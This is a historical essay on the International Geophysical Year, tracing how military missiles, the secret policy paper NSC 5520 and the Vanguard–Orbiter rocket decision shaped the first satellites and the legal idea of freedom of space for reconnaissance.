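# Satellites, Rockets and Military Secrecy in the International Geophysical Year

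## The International Geophysical Year and the rockets it needed

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a program of research on the Earth and its surroundings in space. It ran from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958, and scientists from 67 countries took part. The Soviet Union and the United States launched the first artificial satellites during this period, and both governments presented them as contributions to the program. The rockets that launched them came wholly or partly from weapons work, and the satellites also served military and intelligence aims that neither government made public.

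The plan grew out of two earlier International Polar Years, in 1882–83 and 1932–33, when scientists from many countries observed the polar regions at the same time. On 5 April 1950 the American physicist James Van Allen and his wife Abigail gave a dinner in Silver Spring, Maryland, for the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman. Another guest, the radio scientist Lloyd Berkner, suggested holding a third polar year after twenty-five years instead of fifty. *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year* (Korsmo, 2007) recounts that the date was settled when Chapman remarked that 1957–58 would be a time of maximum solar activity. Some scientific societies wanted to study more than the poles, so the planners widened the project to the whole Earth. According to NASA's *70 Years Ago*, they chose eighteen months to cover a full year in both hemispheres.

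The IGY's sponsor was the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a nongovernmental federation of the world bodies for astronomy, radio science, geodesy and other fields. Its special committee, known by its French initials as CSAGI, ran the program, with Chapman as president and Berkner as vice president. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the IGY states that the committee's members represented scientific unions, not nations. Accounts date the committee's founding anywhere from 1951 to 1953, mostly because ICSU decided to create it in October 1951 and appointed eight people in March 1952, but the members adopted the name CSAGI only in the summer of 1953.

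CSAGI chose the fields of study, looked for gaps in the world's network of stations and pressed for common standards of measurement. It had no expeditions of its own; national committees drew up the programs, found the money and sent out the people. The criteria CSAGI adopted to guide them, set out in the National Academies' *Activities of the U. S. National Committee and Its Subcommittees*, gave top priority to problems that required simultaneous observations at many points by many nations. Participants were to make their results freely available through archives called World Data Centers.

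In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, formed the national committee under the geophysicist Joseph Kaplan. The committee asked Congress for money through the National Science Foundation, and in June 1954 Congress authorized $13 million. Neither the Academy nor the Foundation owned a rocket. The Soviet Union, which did not belong to ICSU, received an invitation in 1953 and accepted about eighteen months later, after the May 1954 deadline for national programs.

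### Research on borrowed missiles

The ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the atmosphere that begins about fifty miles up, bends radio signals back to the ground and so makes long-distance radio possible. Physicists could probe it from below with radio pulses. Ultraviolet light and X-rays from the Sun are the main cause of its charge, but physicists could not observe them from the ground because the air high overhead absorbs them. Balloons stop well below that height, so anyone who wanted to measure the radiation, or the thin air it acts on, had to send instruments up on a sounding rocket, a research rocket that climbs through the upper atmosphere and falls back.

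After the Second World War, only the armed services in the United States could procure rockets with enough thrust, according to *Vanguard*, NASA's history of the first official American satellite program. The Army had captured about a hundred German V-2s, the missiles that had struck London, and brought some 120 German specialists to America. It launched the V-2s from White Sands, New Mexico, to learn about missiles. The range was narrow, so the rockets had to go almost straight up, which was also what atmospheric physicists wanted. The Army invited universities and other agencies to replace the explosive with instruments.

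A V-2 could lift a metric ton to 160 kilometers, so the first experimenters didn't need to make their instruments small or elegant. For a flight in June 1946, Ralph Havens of the Naval Research Laboratory knocked the tip off a car headlight bulb and used the bulb as a pressure gauge. Homer Newell, a physicist at the same laboratory, tells the story in the insider's history reproduced by American Spacecraft. His colleagues also built the telemetry, the radio link that sent instrument readings to the ground, with 23 channels at first and 30 later.

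On 27 February 1946, prospective users of the V-2s met at Princeton and formed a panel to share out the flights. Its members came from the Navy, the Army Signal Corps, General Electric and several universities, and Van Allen chaired it from the end of 1947. The panel had no charter or budget. It advised Army Ordnance on which group should get which V-2, heard reports on each flight, and became the nearest thing the country had to an authority on high-altitude research.

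The supply of V-2s would run out, and a new one would have cost around half a million dollars. The Navy funded two replacements. Van Allen's group at the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University developed the Aerobee, which was small and cheap enough to become the field's most heavily used rocket. The Naval Research Laboratory had the Glenn L. Martin Company build the larger Viking, which steered by swiveling its motor and reached 158 miles in May 1954. Viking was well designed but had almost no customers. American Spacecraft reports that a research group had perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and that one Viking would have used up all of it.

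Research depended on weapons money in other ways too. In 1948 the Navy proposed a hydrogen-fueled test rocket that would climb more than four hundred miles, but dropped it after a public outcry over spending on space. North American Aviation, which had worked on the design, used the experience on an engine for an Air Force missile. That engine later powered the Army rocket that launched the first successful American satellite. Soviet scientists also relied on military missiles for their upper-atmosphere flights, as the historian Asif Siddiqi notes in *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*.

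A sounding rocket could take measurements for only a few minutes above one spot, so it would miss a solar flare that began an hour after it came down. To watch the Sun's radiation continuously, physicists needed an instrument that stayed up.

### Orbits and missiles

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. Engineers at Project RAND, a research unit that the Douglas Aircraft Company ran for the Army Air Forces, did the calculations in *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946). At an altitude of about 300 miles, a satellite must travel at roughly 17,000 miles per hour, and it circles the Earth in about an hour and a half.

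Few orbits are perfect circles, so most have a lowest point, the perigee, and a highest point, the apogee. In January 1957, for instance, the Soviet designer Sergei Korolev proposed a satellite with a perigee of 225 kilometers and an apogee of 500. Perigee largely determines how long a satellite stays in orbit, since even very thin air slows it down. Inclination is the angle between the plane of the orbit and the equator, and it determines which latitudes the satellite crosses. At an inclination of 50 degrees, a satellite travels between 50 degrees north and 50 degrees south. The Earth makes about a sixteenth of a turn during each orbit, so each pass falls well to the west of the last. A satellite in a steeply inclined orbit therefore passes over most of the world's countries within days, with or without their governments' consent.

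A ballistic missile obeys the same laws. Once its engine stops, it coasts along part of an ellipse around the Earth's center, but it is going too slowly for the ellipse to clear the ground, so it comes down at the target. Arguing for a satellite program in the late 1940s, Louis Ridenour of Project RAND put the required speed at 4.4 miles per second for an intercontinental missile and 5.4 for a satellite. (His second figure is higher than the speed in orbit, about 4.7, presumably because it allows for the climb.) By his figures, a satellite needed less than a quarter more speed than a missile, but about half again as much energy for each pound delivered.

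A rocket's gain in speed depends on two things, the velocity of its exhaust and the share of its weight that is fuel. Leaving aside gravity and air resistance:

gain in speed = exhaust velocity × ln (weight with fuel ÷ weight without fuel)

Because of the logarithm, each added pound of fuel adds less speed than the one before. RAND's engineers concluded that no single rocket burning alcohol or hydrogen could reach orbit, so they turned to stages, in which a large rocket carries a smaller one and then drops away. Their alcohol-fueled design had four stages. Each burned about three fifths of its starting weight, including the stages and payload above it, which makes the ratio in the formula 2.5 and its logarithm about 0.92. Four stages therefore give 3.7 times the exhaust velocity. With an exhaust velocity of 1.5 miles per second, a fair value for alcohol and liquid oxygen, the total is about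 5.5 miles per second, just enough to reach orbit. The vehicle would weigh 233,669 pounds at takeoff and put 500 pounds into orbit.

A missile that can throw a heavy warhead between continents can usually put something lighter into orbit, perhaps with another stage on top. The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), needed little change to launch a satellite. Korolev's bureau called its planned scientific satellite Object D because it was the rocket's fifth type of payload, after Objects A, B, V and G, which were containers for nuclear warheads. Siddiqi writes that to launch the satellite, the engineers raised the performance of the main engines, removed a radio package and replaced the warhead's nose covering.

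The two jobs differ at the end of the flight. A warhead must survive reentry and land near its target, while a satellite needs a final push at the right height and in very nearly the right direction. Even so, the military also saw a possible use for research rockets. In July 1954 the Air Force asked the Naval Research Laboratory whether an improved Viking research rocket could test the reentry of ICBM warheads.

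### The Rome resolution

By then several American military offices had studied satellites in secret. Because of this secrecy, members of the rocket panel who worked for the services did not feel free to press the idea, and the panel recommended only sounding rockets for the IGY. S. Fred Singer, a physicist who had flown cosmic-ray instruments at White Sands, felt no such restraint. He described a 45-kilogram research satellite at a congress in Zurich in August 1953 and then promoted it wherever he could. In American Spacecraft's *The Academy of Sciences Stakes a Claim*, Newell recalls that specialists with access to the classified work thought Singer's estimates somewhat too hopeful but could not explain why in public. According to NASA, no more than five or six men at the National Academy had ever seen the Navy and RAND studies. The civilians who would have to judge a scientific satellite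 therefore had to repeat much of the military's work.

Berkner moved the proposal through the scientific unions. He was president of the International Scientific Radio Union (URSI) and vice president of CSAGI, and he advised the Defense and State Departments. He set up two small groups, under Singer and Newell, to consider what a satellite could do for science. On 2 September 1954 URSI passed a cautious resolution. The French text in its *Bulletin N° 88* (1954), which does not use the word "satellite", draws attention to "vehicles" controlled from the ground that would permit continuous observation of the Sun's ultraviolet light and X-rays, especially during flares. On 20 September the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics went further and recommended that scientists consider small satellites.

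CSAGI met in Rome at the end of the month. On the eve of the meeting, Berkner called ten colleagues to his hotel room, anxious that the proposal be more than wishful thinking. They argued for six hours about whether a satellite small enough to launch could carry enough reliable instruments to justify its cost, and whether it would take resources from sounding rockets, which, unlike a satellite, could measure the air at successive heights. When Newell warned that batteries might bubble in weightlessness, the geophysicist Athelstan Spilhaus banged his fist and shouted, "Then we'll get batteries that won't!" Berkner and Spilhaus also spoke of the prestige awaiting the first nation to succeed, so national rivalry was part of the discussion before the proposal reached the committee. The group agreed unanimously to support the proposal.

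On 4 October 1954 CSAGI adopted the proposal. Citing the importance of long-running observations and the advanced state of rocketry, it recommended "that thought be given to the launching of small satellite vehicles" and to their instruments, power supply and telemetry. The recommendation was not binding, and only two countries had any prospect of acting on it. According to NASA, the Soviet delegates listened to the discussion without objecting, commenting or asking questions. Siddiqi believes the proposal surprised them. They may not have known that Korolev had sent their government a satellite proposal that May. The White House responded on 29 July 1955 by announcing that the United States would launch satellites for the IGY.

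### What there was to share or withhold

A satellite flight has four parts, and governments had different reasons to disclose or conceal each of them.

The payload is whatever the rocket carries, in this case the satellite and its instruments. A description of a Geiger counter reveals nothing about a weapon, and other scientists need that description to plan matching observations. But when the launch vehicle, the rocket itself, is also used as a missile, its thrust, guidance and launch site are military information. The two kinds of information can't be fully separated, because anyone who knows the payload's weight and the height of its orbit can work out the minimum power of the rocket that launched it.

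Tracking means locating the satellite by telescope or by its radio signal. An observer can use a series of observations to calculate the orbital elements, the few numbers that describe an orbit and predict the satellite's position. A government can delay publishing these numbers, but it cannot stop foreigners from tracking the satellite and calculating them. The data are the instruments' readings, which are sent as telemetry and are much easier to keep secret. Anyone with a suitable receiver can record the signal, but the recording is close to useless without the key showing which channel belongs to which instrument and how each instrument was calibrated.

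White Sands had already shown how hard it is to publish the science from a military rocket while keeping the rocket secret. To work out the density of the air from pressures along the side of a V-2, physicists needed its track and design information about how air flows around that particular rocket. The Army accordingly left V-2 designs, firing schedules and flight information unclassified. But the panel had been winning support by listing military uses for its results, including missile design and the behavior of warheads on reentry, and the openness looked odder as that argument succeeded. In October 1952 a Defense Department official told the panel that the military had again raised the question of classifying upper-atmosphere data. The members agreed unanimously to resist. They would accept secrecy for particular applications but not for the measurements, and they won. The Army gave up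 little by this openness, because the V-2 was a defeated enemy's weapon and the Soviet Union had captured examples of its own, but neither was true of an ICBM.

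## NSC 5520 and the scientific satellite as a legal precedent for reconnaissance

Two months before the White House promised a satellite for the IGY, President Dwight Eisenhower approved a secret policy for launching one. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on defense and foreign affairs, had set it out in a paper, NSC 5520. The paper sought scientific results and the prestige of being first, but it also had a legal purpose. The Air Force was planning a much larger satellite to photograph the Soviet Union. Foreign countries would find it harder to object to that satellite if a small scientific one had already passed over them without permission.

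### The fear of surprise attack

American leaders in the early 1950s feared another Pearl Harbor, this time with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, thermonuclear weapons followed within five years, and the West knew very little about Soviet forces. *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992) recounts that in 1954 Eisenhower took the problem to the scientists who advised his Office of Defense Mobilization. He told them that modern weapons made it easier for a closed society to prepare an attack in secret. They set up the Technological Capabilities Panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

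The panel's report of 14 February 1955 (dated from an NSC record reproduced by NASA) called for new missiles and a line of warning radars across the Arctic. Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, led the panel's intelligence section. His group backed the U-2, a spy plane that would fly above 70,000 feet, about 20,000 feet higher than any known fighter. The group also recommended starting work immediately on a small scientific satellite. Because the satellite would fly far above national airspace, it could establish "freedom of space" in international law before any military satellite needed it.

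In March 1954 Project RAND had already described a military satellite that would scan the ground with a television camera. *Origins of the USAF Space Program* (Perry, 1961) dates the Air Force's formal requirement for a reconnaissance satellite to March 1955. The Air Force hoped to have it working in 1963. Killian's panel had proposed setting a legal precedent for such a satellite, but Killian himself thought it a "peripheral project" and, by Hall's account, gave it no active support until after Sputnik.

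### Bissell's memos

The idea had appeared before the panel's report, in September 1954 memos from the office of Richard Bissell, who had joined the CIA that year as a special assistant to its director, Allen Dulles, and soon ran the U-2 program. The historian Dwayne Day found the memos in the National Archives and described them in *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy* in The Space Review. Bissell told Dulles that the first satellite should go up in a peaceful setting and that the IGY was a unique opportunity to do this. On 24 September he drafted a memo for Dulles to send to Eisenhower, writing that a scientific launch would avoid "any military stigma" and set a precedent that would make later launches easier. Dulles apparently never sent it. CSAGI adopted its satellite resolution in Rome on 4 October.

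Day argues that the U-2 led Bissell to the legal question. The plane would plainly violate Soviet sovereignty, so Day reasons that Bissell must have asked at what height a craft stopped doing so, and whether orbit might be international territory like the open ocean. This is a reconstruction; the Bissell passages Day quotes discuss precedent and stigma but never mention airspace.

Day at first credited Bissell with inventing the idea of freedom of space, then corrected himself in *Bissell's people*, published in The Space Review. A young Air Force officer on Bissell's staff, still unidentified, wrote the first memo. Day strongly suspects that Bissell passed the idea on to Killian's panel, but he has no document showing it. He also considered whether the CIA had prompted Lloyd Berkner, who was in Europe that same month promoting a satellite for the IGY. He doubts it, because the agency was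 still making up its mind and would probably have told Berkner to wait. Bissell's aide had also noted that someone had already proposed an IGY satellite. The intelligence officers seem to have found a scientific proposal that suited them and built on it.

### What the paper laid down

The scientists made their own request on 14 March 1955, when Joseph Kaplan, the chairman of the American IGY committee, asked the government for a satellite of about fifty pounds that other countries could inspect before launch and track in flight. His committee called the project the Long Playing Rocket and kept its discussions private. The U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year's *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (1955) and the attached letters show that members were unsure how open the project could be. On 6 May Kaplan saw "no fundamental classification problem" with the rockets,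 since industry sold the Viking and the Aerobee commercially. On 18 May the full committee accepted that the vehicle, fuel and launching system would probably raise security problems. But it still insisted that other participating nations be free to inspect the satellite, which members called the bird.

The government's own paper was ready two days later, and it separated public from classified information in almost the same way. The National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955) consists of a twelve-paragraph draft policy, a financial appendix and two annexes. The NSC's Planning Board prepared it at the request of the Defense Department, and Hall gives the main credit to Donald Quarles, the assistant secretary of defense for research and development. The board believed that adapted versions of existing rocket parts could put a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds into orbit in 1957–58. It estimated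 the cost at about $20 million: $10–15 million for the vehicle, $2.5 million for tracking instruments and $2.5 million for logistics. The satellite and much of the information about its orbit would be public, but the means of launching it would stay classified.

NSC 5520 gave several reasons for launching a satellite. Scientists could calculate the density of the upper air from the decay of the satellite's orbit, and the results would also help military communications and missile research. The first country to succeed would gain prestige. Since everyone would see the connection between a satellite and an intercontinental missile, a Soviet success might also weaken other countries' resolve to resist Communist threats. The satellite would provide "a test of the principle" of freedom of space, and preliminary studies had found no legal obstacle to launching it. Anticipating a popular fear, NSC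 5520 also explained that nobody could drop a bomb from a satellite, because the bomb would continue alongside it in orbit.

Government reviewers cut the passage linking this test to spying from the version of NSC 5520 they released in the 1980s, and restored it only in 1996. The passage reported the panel's view that "intelligence applications warrant an immediate program" leading to a very small satellite.

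The paper's last paragraph deals with the IGY. The United States should try to launch under international auspices "in order to emphasize its peaceful purposes", but only if the arrangement met four conditions. It had to:

- leave the United States free to act as it chose on satellites and related programs;
- cause no delay to the American satellite or to connected research and development;
- protect classified information, including how the rocket worked;
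- avoid any step that implied a need for prior consent from the countries below.

The legal strategy depended on the fourth condition. A government that asks permission concedes that the other side may refuse. If the United States had asked India to approve a scientific flight, it would have struggled to explain why it didn't need Soviet approval for a reconnaissance flight. The drafters also wanted to be free to leave the IGY if its procedures caused difficulties. The IGY suited them because a launch could benefit from its reputation without being subject to its veto.

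### Rockefeller's annex and the approval

Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, commented on the Defense Department's proposal on 17 May, and the Planning Board attached his comments as an annex. He was more concerned with propaganda than with law. He called the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose" and expected that if the Americans won, Moscow would exploit superstition and fears of a military threat. He therefore argued that the project needed sponsors who were hard to criticize, and "many voices speaking for numbers of nations" to calm the public.

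Rockefeller also advised Washington to announce its offer publicly at the same moment it made the offer through IGY channels. Soviet scientists belonged to the IGY and would hear of the offer, and without a simultaneous announcement the Soviet Union could respond with an offer of its own or claim that it had already launched a satellite. He also saw an advantage in Soviet membership, because if Moscow called the satellite a menace, the United States could reply that the Soviet Union had taken part in the body that endorsed it. He suggested that the American ambassador announce the project at the United Nations and promise to share what scientists learned from the flight, though "needless to say" not the method of launching.

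According to Hall, the NSC endorsed the policy on 26 May, and Eisenhower approved it the next day after thinking it over. Day's article in The Space Review puts the approval in March 1955, the month of Kaplan's request. That cannot be right, because the draft is dated 20 May and its cover note submits it to the Council for the 26 May meeting.

By April 1957 the program's estimated cost had risen to $110 million, and the Council had to decide whether to continue. In the minutes of that discussion, published as National Security Council (1957), Eisenhower complains that the scientists were loading the satellite with costly instruments when the prestige depended only on getting it into orbit. Dulles and the State Department also defended the program on grounds of prestige, and the president of the National Academy spoke for the science. Nobody mentions overflight in the released text, but that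 text has cuts, so the omission proves little about how much the legal motive mattered to these officials. The discussion does show that prestige was an aim in its own right and not just a cover for the legal one.

### How a flight could make law

The Chicago Convention, which 52 countries signed in 1944, gives each state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970, but it always took the rule seriously and often complained about intruders (Sislin and Caddell, *From U-2 to CORONA*, 2017). No treaty, however, fixed the height at which airspace stopped. Lawyers later proposed boundaries ranging from twelve miles to infinity. Some favored the greatest height at which wings still give lift. Others preferred the lowest height at which a satellite can complete one orbit, which would by definition put every satellite outside national territory.

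In the absence of a treaty, lawyers look to custom, meaning what states do and whether other states accept it as lawful. A government that knows of an act and does not object weakens its own case for objecting when someone repeats it. An announced scientific flight was therefore more useful to Washington than a secret military one, because everyone would know about it and governments whose own scientists were taking part in the IGY were unlikely to protest at one of its experiments. After enough unprotested passes, the United States could argue that orbit was open to all, as the high seas are, and then send up a reconnaissance satellite under the same rule.

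The argument is weakest at this final step, because a government could tolerate the passage of a ten-pound scientific instrument and still object to espionage. Choosing such an innocent satellite made protest unlikely, but it also let Washington's future critics distinguish peaceful passage from spying.

The proposed orbits also made for a weak precedent, because they would have crossed little or no Soviet territory. In their technical annex, the NSC's advisers examined a launch from Florida into an orbit that reached 35 degrees north and south. The southern tip of the Soviet Union, on the Afghan border, lay at about 35 degrees, so the satellite would barely have touched Soviet territory. Kaplan's committee wanted an equatorial orbit, which would have stayed more than two thousand miles away. Any silence would then have come from governments such as those of India and Egypt, and Moscow could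 have answered that their silence did not bind it. The advisers listed the wide reach of the Florida orbit as a drawback because it might require a good deal more diplomatic negotiation, although the policy was to ask for nobody's consent.

### The public version

On 27 July 1955 Eisenhower met Quarles, the State Department's Herbert Hoover Jr. and Alan Waterman, director of the National Science Foundation, to decide how to announce the satellite. Hall reports that they agreed that the White House would issue a general statement, scientific bodies would provide the details, and the announcement would not link the satellite to military missiles. Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, briefed reporters on 28 July and issued the formal text, the *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955), the next day. The Eisenhower Library's *International Geophysical Year* guide lists a companion release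 of the same date from the Foundation and the National Academy.

Hagerty announced that the president had approved plans to launch small satellites as part of American participation in the IGY. He said they would let scientists everywhere make sustained observations beyond the atmosphere for the first time, and that Eisenhower was gratified to give all nations "this important and unique opportunity for the advancement of science". All of this agreed with NSC 5520, and because the scientific purpose was real, the cover did not require Hagerty to lie. He left out the race with the Soviet Union, the value of the results for missile research, the test of freedom of space and the intelligence satellite that test was meant to protect.

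Eisenhower kept to this version. In his *Statement by the President* (1957), which he issued five days after Sputnik, he traced the IGY satellite to the Rome meeting of October 1954, with the scientists and their resolution. In his memoirs, which NASA quotes, he wrote that the satellite was to go up "strictly as a peaceful scientific experiment" and that the program would involve no secret missile information. Sislin and Caddell quote a top-secret plan for publicity that shows how deliberate the emphasis was. Officials were to stress the international origins of the project, its scientific nature and the availability of its results. (The two authors date the plan to 1954, but its subject is the American decision to launch satellites, which Eisenhower made in May 1955.)

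By October 1957 the NSC was sending updates for holders of NSC 5520 to some leading civilians, including Waterman and Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy. But the secrecy that protected the legal plan also kept it from military leaders whose work depended on it. In 1956 the administration restrained officials from discussing space flight in public, to avoid an international debate about overflight. Hall writes that American military leaders, unaware of the Council's deliberations, entirely failed to understand why. They included John Medaris and James Gavin, two Army generals responsible for developing rockets.

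### Open Skies

On 21 July 1955, a week before Hagerty's briefing, Eisenhower had tried to get the same photographs by agreement. At a summit in Geneva, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected this "Open Skies" offer as an "espionage plot". Eisenhower later said he had expected a refusal but thought the offer was a good move. Each side would have gained the same access, but the Soviet Union had far more to lose because much of what its planners wanted to know about America was already public.

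Under Open Skies, a country kept control of its airspace and would open it voluntarily, so one refusal ended the proposal. The satellite plan required only that no country protest. By mid-1956 Eisenhower was sending the U-2 over the Soviet Union without any legal justification. Soviet radar tracked the flights from the start, and Moscow protested privately while its engineers worked on shooting the planes down. Moscow also protested against the camera balloons that the Americans floated across Soviet territory.

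### Sputnik and after

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik into an orbit inclined at about 65 degrees, which carried it over almost every country, including the United States. The Soviet Union had not asked for any country's consent, and no government formally protested against the overflights. Many Americans were frightened by the prospect of bombs and missiles, but few complained of trespass. One Soviet scholar argued that Sputnik had not flown over any country, because the countries had passed beneath it as the Earth turned.

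Four days after the launch, Quarles, by then deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Soviets had helped to establish "the international characteristic of orbital space", a phrase Sislin and Caddell quote from the meeting. Eisenhower and the others agreed that the United States stood to gain far more information from free use of orbit than the Soviet Union did. Sputnik was a better precedent than the planned American satellite because the government most likely to object to reconnaissance had now flown over other countries, at latitudes that the orbit planned from Florida would never have reached. But the United States had lost prestige, which Rockefeller had said it must not lose. Eisenhower nevertheless told the NSC on 10 October that it should keep to the program in NSC 5520.

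The administration then took care not to lose this advantage. A nuclear weapon in orbit would have given every country below a reason to reject free passage. When Air Force officers briefed Quarles on their satellite program on 16 October, he objected to any suggestion that satellites might carry such weapons and ordered the officers to drop the idea from their planning. Generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt protested that they had no assurance the Soviets would do the same, but Quarles did not change his mind.

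International acceptance of satellite overflight came in stages. In 1959 a United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space accepted that states could launch and fly space vehicles regardless of the territory beneath them. But the Soviet Union had boycotted the committee, and the committee limited the principle to flights with peaceful uses, a distinction the American plan had left open. American officials responded by defining "peaceful" as "not aggressive", which allowed satellites to carry cameras but not bombs.

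Khrushchev's remarks suggest that he cared less about satellites than about aircraft. In May 1960, after Soviet forces shot down a U-2, he demanded an apology from Eisenhower at a summit in Paris. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, told him that Soviet satellites were crossing France every day "without my permission" and that he was making no fuss. Khrushchev replied he was concerned only with craft with a man in them. Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes. Three months later the first successful American reconnaissance satellite, Corona, returned pictures of the Soviet Union, and Moscow did not protest.

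The Soviet government was slower to give way in public. In September 1963 its ambassador to the United Nations proposed that a declaration of legal principles for space prohibit using satellites to gather intelligence. The General Assembly adopted the declaration that December without the ban. The Soviet Union already had its own photographic satellites when it proposed the ban. Khrushchev had told the American ambassador in July 1962 that he had seen these satellites' pictures of airfields, and in 1964 he offered, through an American journalist, to swap photographs with President Lyndon Johnson.

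State Department officials who reviewed the position in January 1964 considered satellite reconnaissance accepted in practice but not in law. Sislin and Caddell attribute this acceptance to the fact that both powers had more to gain than to lose from free access to orbit. Precedent alone does not explain it. Sputnik had made it very hard for Moscow to deny a right of passage, but Moscow still tried to outlaw satellite spying six years later, when both countries were already taking pictures from orbit. Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, thought in 1964 that Moscow might share the American aim and be withholding public acceptance as a bargaining chip. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the two powers agreed that no state could claim sovereignty over outer space, but the treaty did not mention reconnaissance or define where airspace ends.

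## Why Vanguard was chosen over the Army's Redstone

NSC 5520 committed the United States to a scientific satellite but did not specify which rocket would carry it. Donald Quarles, the assistant secretary of defense who had done most to shape the policy, had to choose among three proposals from the armed services. In August 1955 his advisory committee preferred a rocket that the Naval Research Laboratory had yet to build over one based on the Redstone, an Army missile already in flight tests. The Navy's project became Vanguard. The committee's records give little support to the common explanation that Vanguard won because a research rocket made the satellite look civilian and so protected the plan for freedom of space.

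### The committee and its instructions

Quarles gave the question to eight civilians, usually called the Stewart Committee after their chairman, Homer Stewart of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. According to NASA's *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program*, the others were:

- Charles Lauritsen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology
- Joseph Kaplan, the chairman of the American IGY committee
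- Richard Porter, a consultant to General Electric's missile division
- George Clement of RAND
- Clifford Furnas, the chancellor of the University of Buffalo
- J. Barkley Rosser, a Cornell mathematician who worked on the ballistics of rockets
- Robert McMath, an astronomer at the University of Michigan

Quarles picked two of the eight members, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each nominated two. Nobody ever revealed which service had nominated whom. Some members had ties to a competitor. Stewart's laboratory had suggested the upper stages of the Army's rocket, General Electric hoped to build the engine for the Navy's, and Kaplan's committee had asked for a much heavier satellite than the Army was offering.

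Quarles's office told the members that the satellite must not interfere with ballistic missiles and that they should treat it as purely scientific and disregard its political significance. The members did not see the paper that went to the National Security Council, or Nelson Rockefeller's warning that the country could not afford to lose the race. As far as they knew, a launch in late 1958 would serve as well as one in 1957.

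They agreed on nine criteria: the smallest useful payload and altitude, the life of the orbit, tracking, room for growth, use of existing facilities and skills, delay to military projects, scientific value, "broad national interest" and cost over five years. Overflight was not listed. Although "broad national interest" could have covered it, NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan* concludes that the members took the phrase to mean a successful launch at an acceptable cost, without harm to the missile programs.

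### Three proposals

| | Air Force (Atlas) | Army (Orbiter) | Naval Research Laboratory (Viking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Two | Four: a Redstone and three stages of small solid-fuel rockets | Three: an improved Viking, an Aerobee-Hi and a solid-fuel rocket |
| Satellite | At least 150 pounds | 5 pounds at first | 40 pounds, reduced in August to 21.5 |
| Tracking | Little detail | Optical, with radio added by July 1955 | Minitrack, a radio system |
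| Readiness | First flights of the Atlas-B due in early 1958 | First orbital attempt in January 1957 | 30 months, reduced in August to 18 |
| Estimated cost | $16.35 million | $17.7 million | No total at first, then $12 million |
| Risk to missile work | Certain to compete with the ICBM for engines, staff and facilities | Used a missile and its test facilities | Used a research rocket, but needed room on a missile range |

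The Air Force offered Atlas only in case the committee rejected both other proposals. Its spokesman admitted that even a minimal satellite would interfere with development of the ICBM, and the committee set the plan aside.

Orbiter was the work of Wernher von Braun, who had led Germany's V-2 program and now designed missiles at the Army's Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. He worked with the Office of Naval Research, so the Navy had people on both sides of the contest. Orbiter's great advantage was its first stage, which produced 75,000 pounds of thrust and had been in development for nearly four years. Its satellite was much less impressive because it weighed only five pounds, which left little room for instruments, and the original plan had relied on telescopes to find such a small object.

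The Naval Research Laboratory, unlike the Army, was stronger on the satellite than on the rocket. Its engineers were vague about parts of the rocket and didn't explain how the satellite would separate from the last stage. But they had worked out the satellite in detail, allotting 8 pounds to the casing, 10 to instruments, 12 to batteries, 2 to tracking equipment and 2 to telemetry. They also named the first two experiments, one to measure hydrogen in space and the other to look for an electric current circling the Earth.

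They proposed two versions of the rocket. The simpler had two solid-fuel stages on top of the Viking and could be ready in two years. It would release the satellite at about 200 miles, where an aiming error of more than 0.67 degrees would let the perigee drop too far into the atmosphere. The other version had a liquid-fuel second stage, the Aerobee-Hi, and would take six months longer. It would coast to an altitude of 300 miles before the last stage fired, and at that height an aiming error of up to 2 degrees would be acceptable. Most of the committee preferred this version despite the delay.

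### The vote and the appeal

The committee voted on 3 August 1955, with McMath absent because of illness. Three members chose the laboratory's plan, and Stewart and Furnas chose Orbiter. The remaining two said they weren't experts on guided missiles and joined the larger group, which made the result five to two. If McMath had come and voted for Orbiter, the first count would have been three to three, and the two undecided members might have chosen Orbiter too.

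The majority thought that three single rockets would be more reliable than Orbiter's clusters. Clement had flown to Alabama a week earlier to look at the Redstone and judged it too heavy for the job. The majority also expected the Navy's design to lead to better spacecraft later, and they wanted to keep the satellite separate from missile work. Stewart and Furnas replied that the Redstone had power to spare, while the Viking plan had margins "at the limit of current engineering knowledge" and depended on fuels that nobody had properly tested.

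All seven agreed that the laboratory had the better satellite and tracking system. Furnas later wrote that the committee would have liked to put the Navy's instruments on the Army's rocket, but that no service would give people, money or even information to a project that brought credit to another. He called the choice between the two complete plans a "toss-up".

The Army appealed. On 15 August Major General Leslie Simon of Army Ordnance wrote that Orbiter could make its first orbital flight in January 1957, about when the Soviet Union might be ready. He calculated that it could put 18 pounds into an orbit with a 216-mile perigee using its existing engine, and could lift 162 pounds by August 1957 with a larger one. He gave the Viking plan little chance of success within the IGY.

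The next day Quarles came close to overturning the vote, as the historian Michael Neufeld found in the declassified minutes of Quarles's policy committee for research and development. Quarles argued for a joint program in which the Army's rocket would launch the Naval Research Laboratory's satellite. Furnas said his colleagues had wanted this combination but thought it impossible. Quarles did not get it, and he sent the question back to the Stewart Committee.

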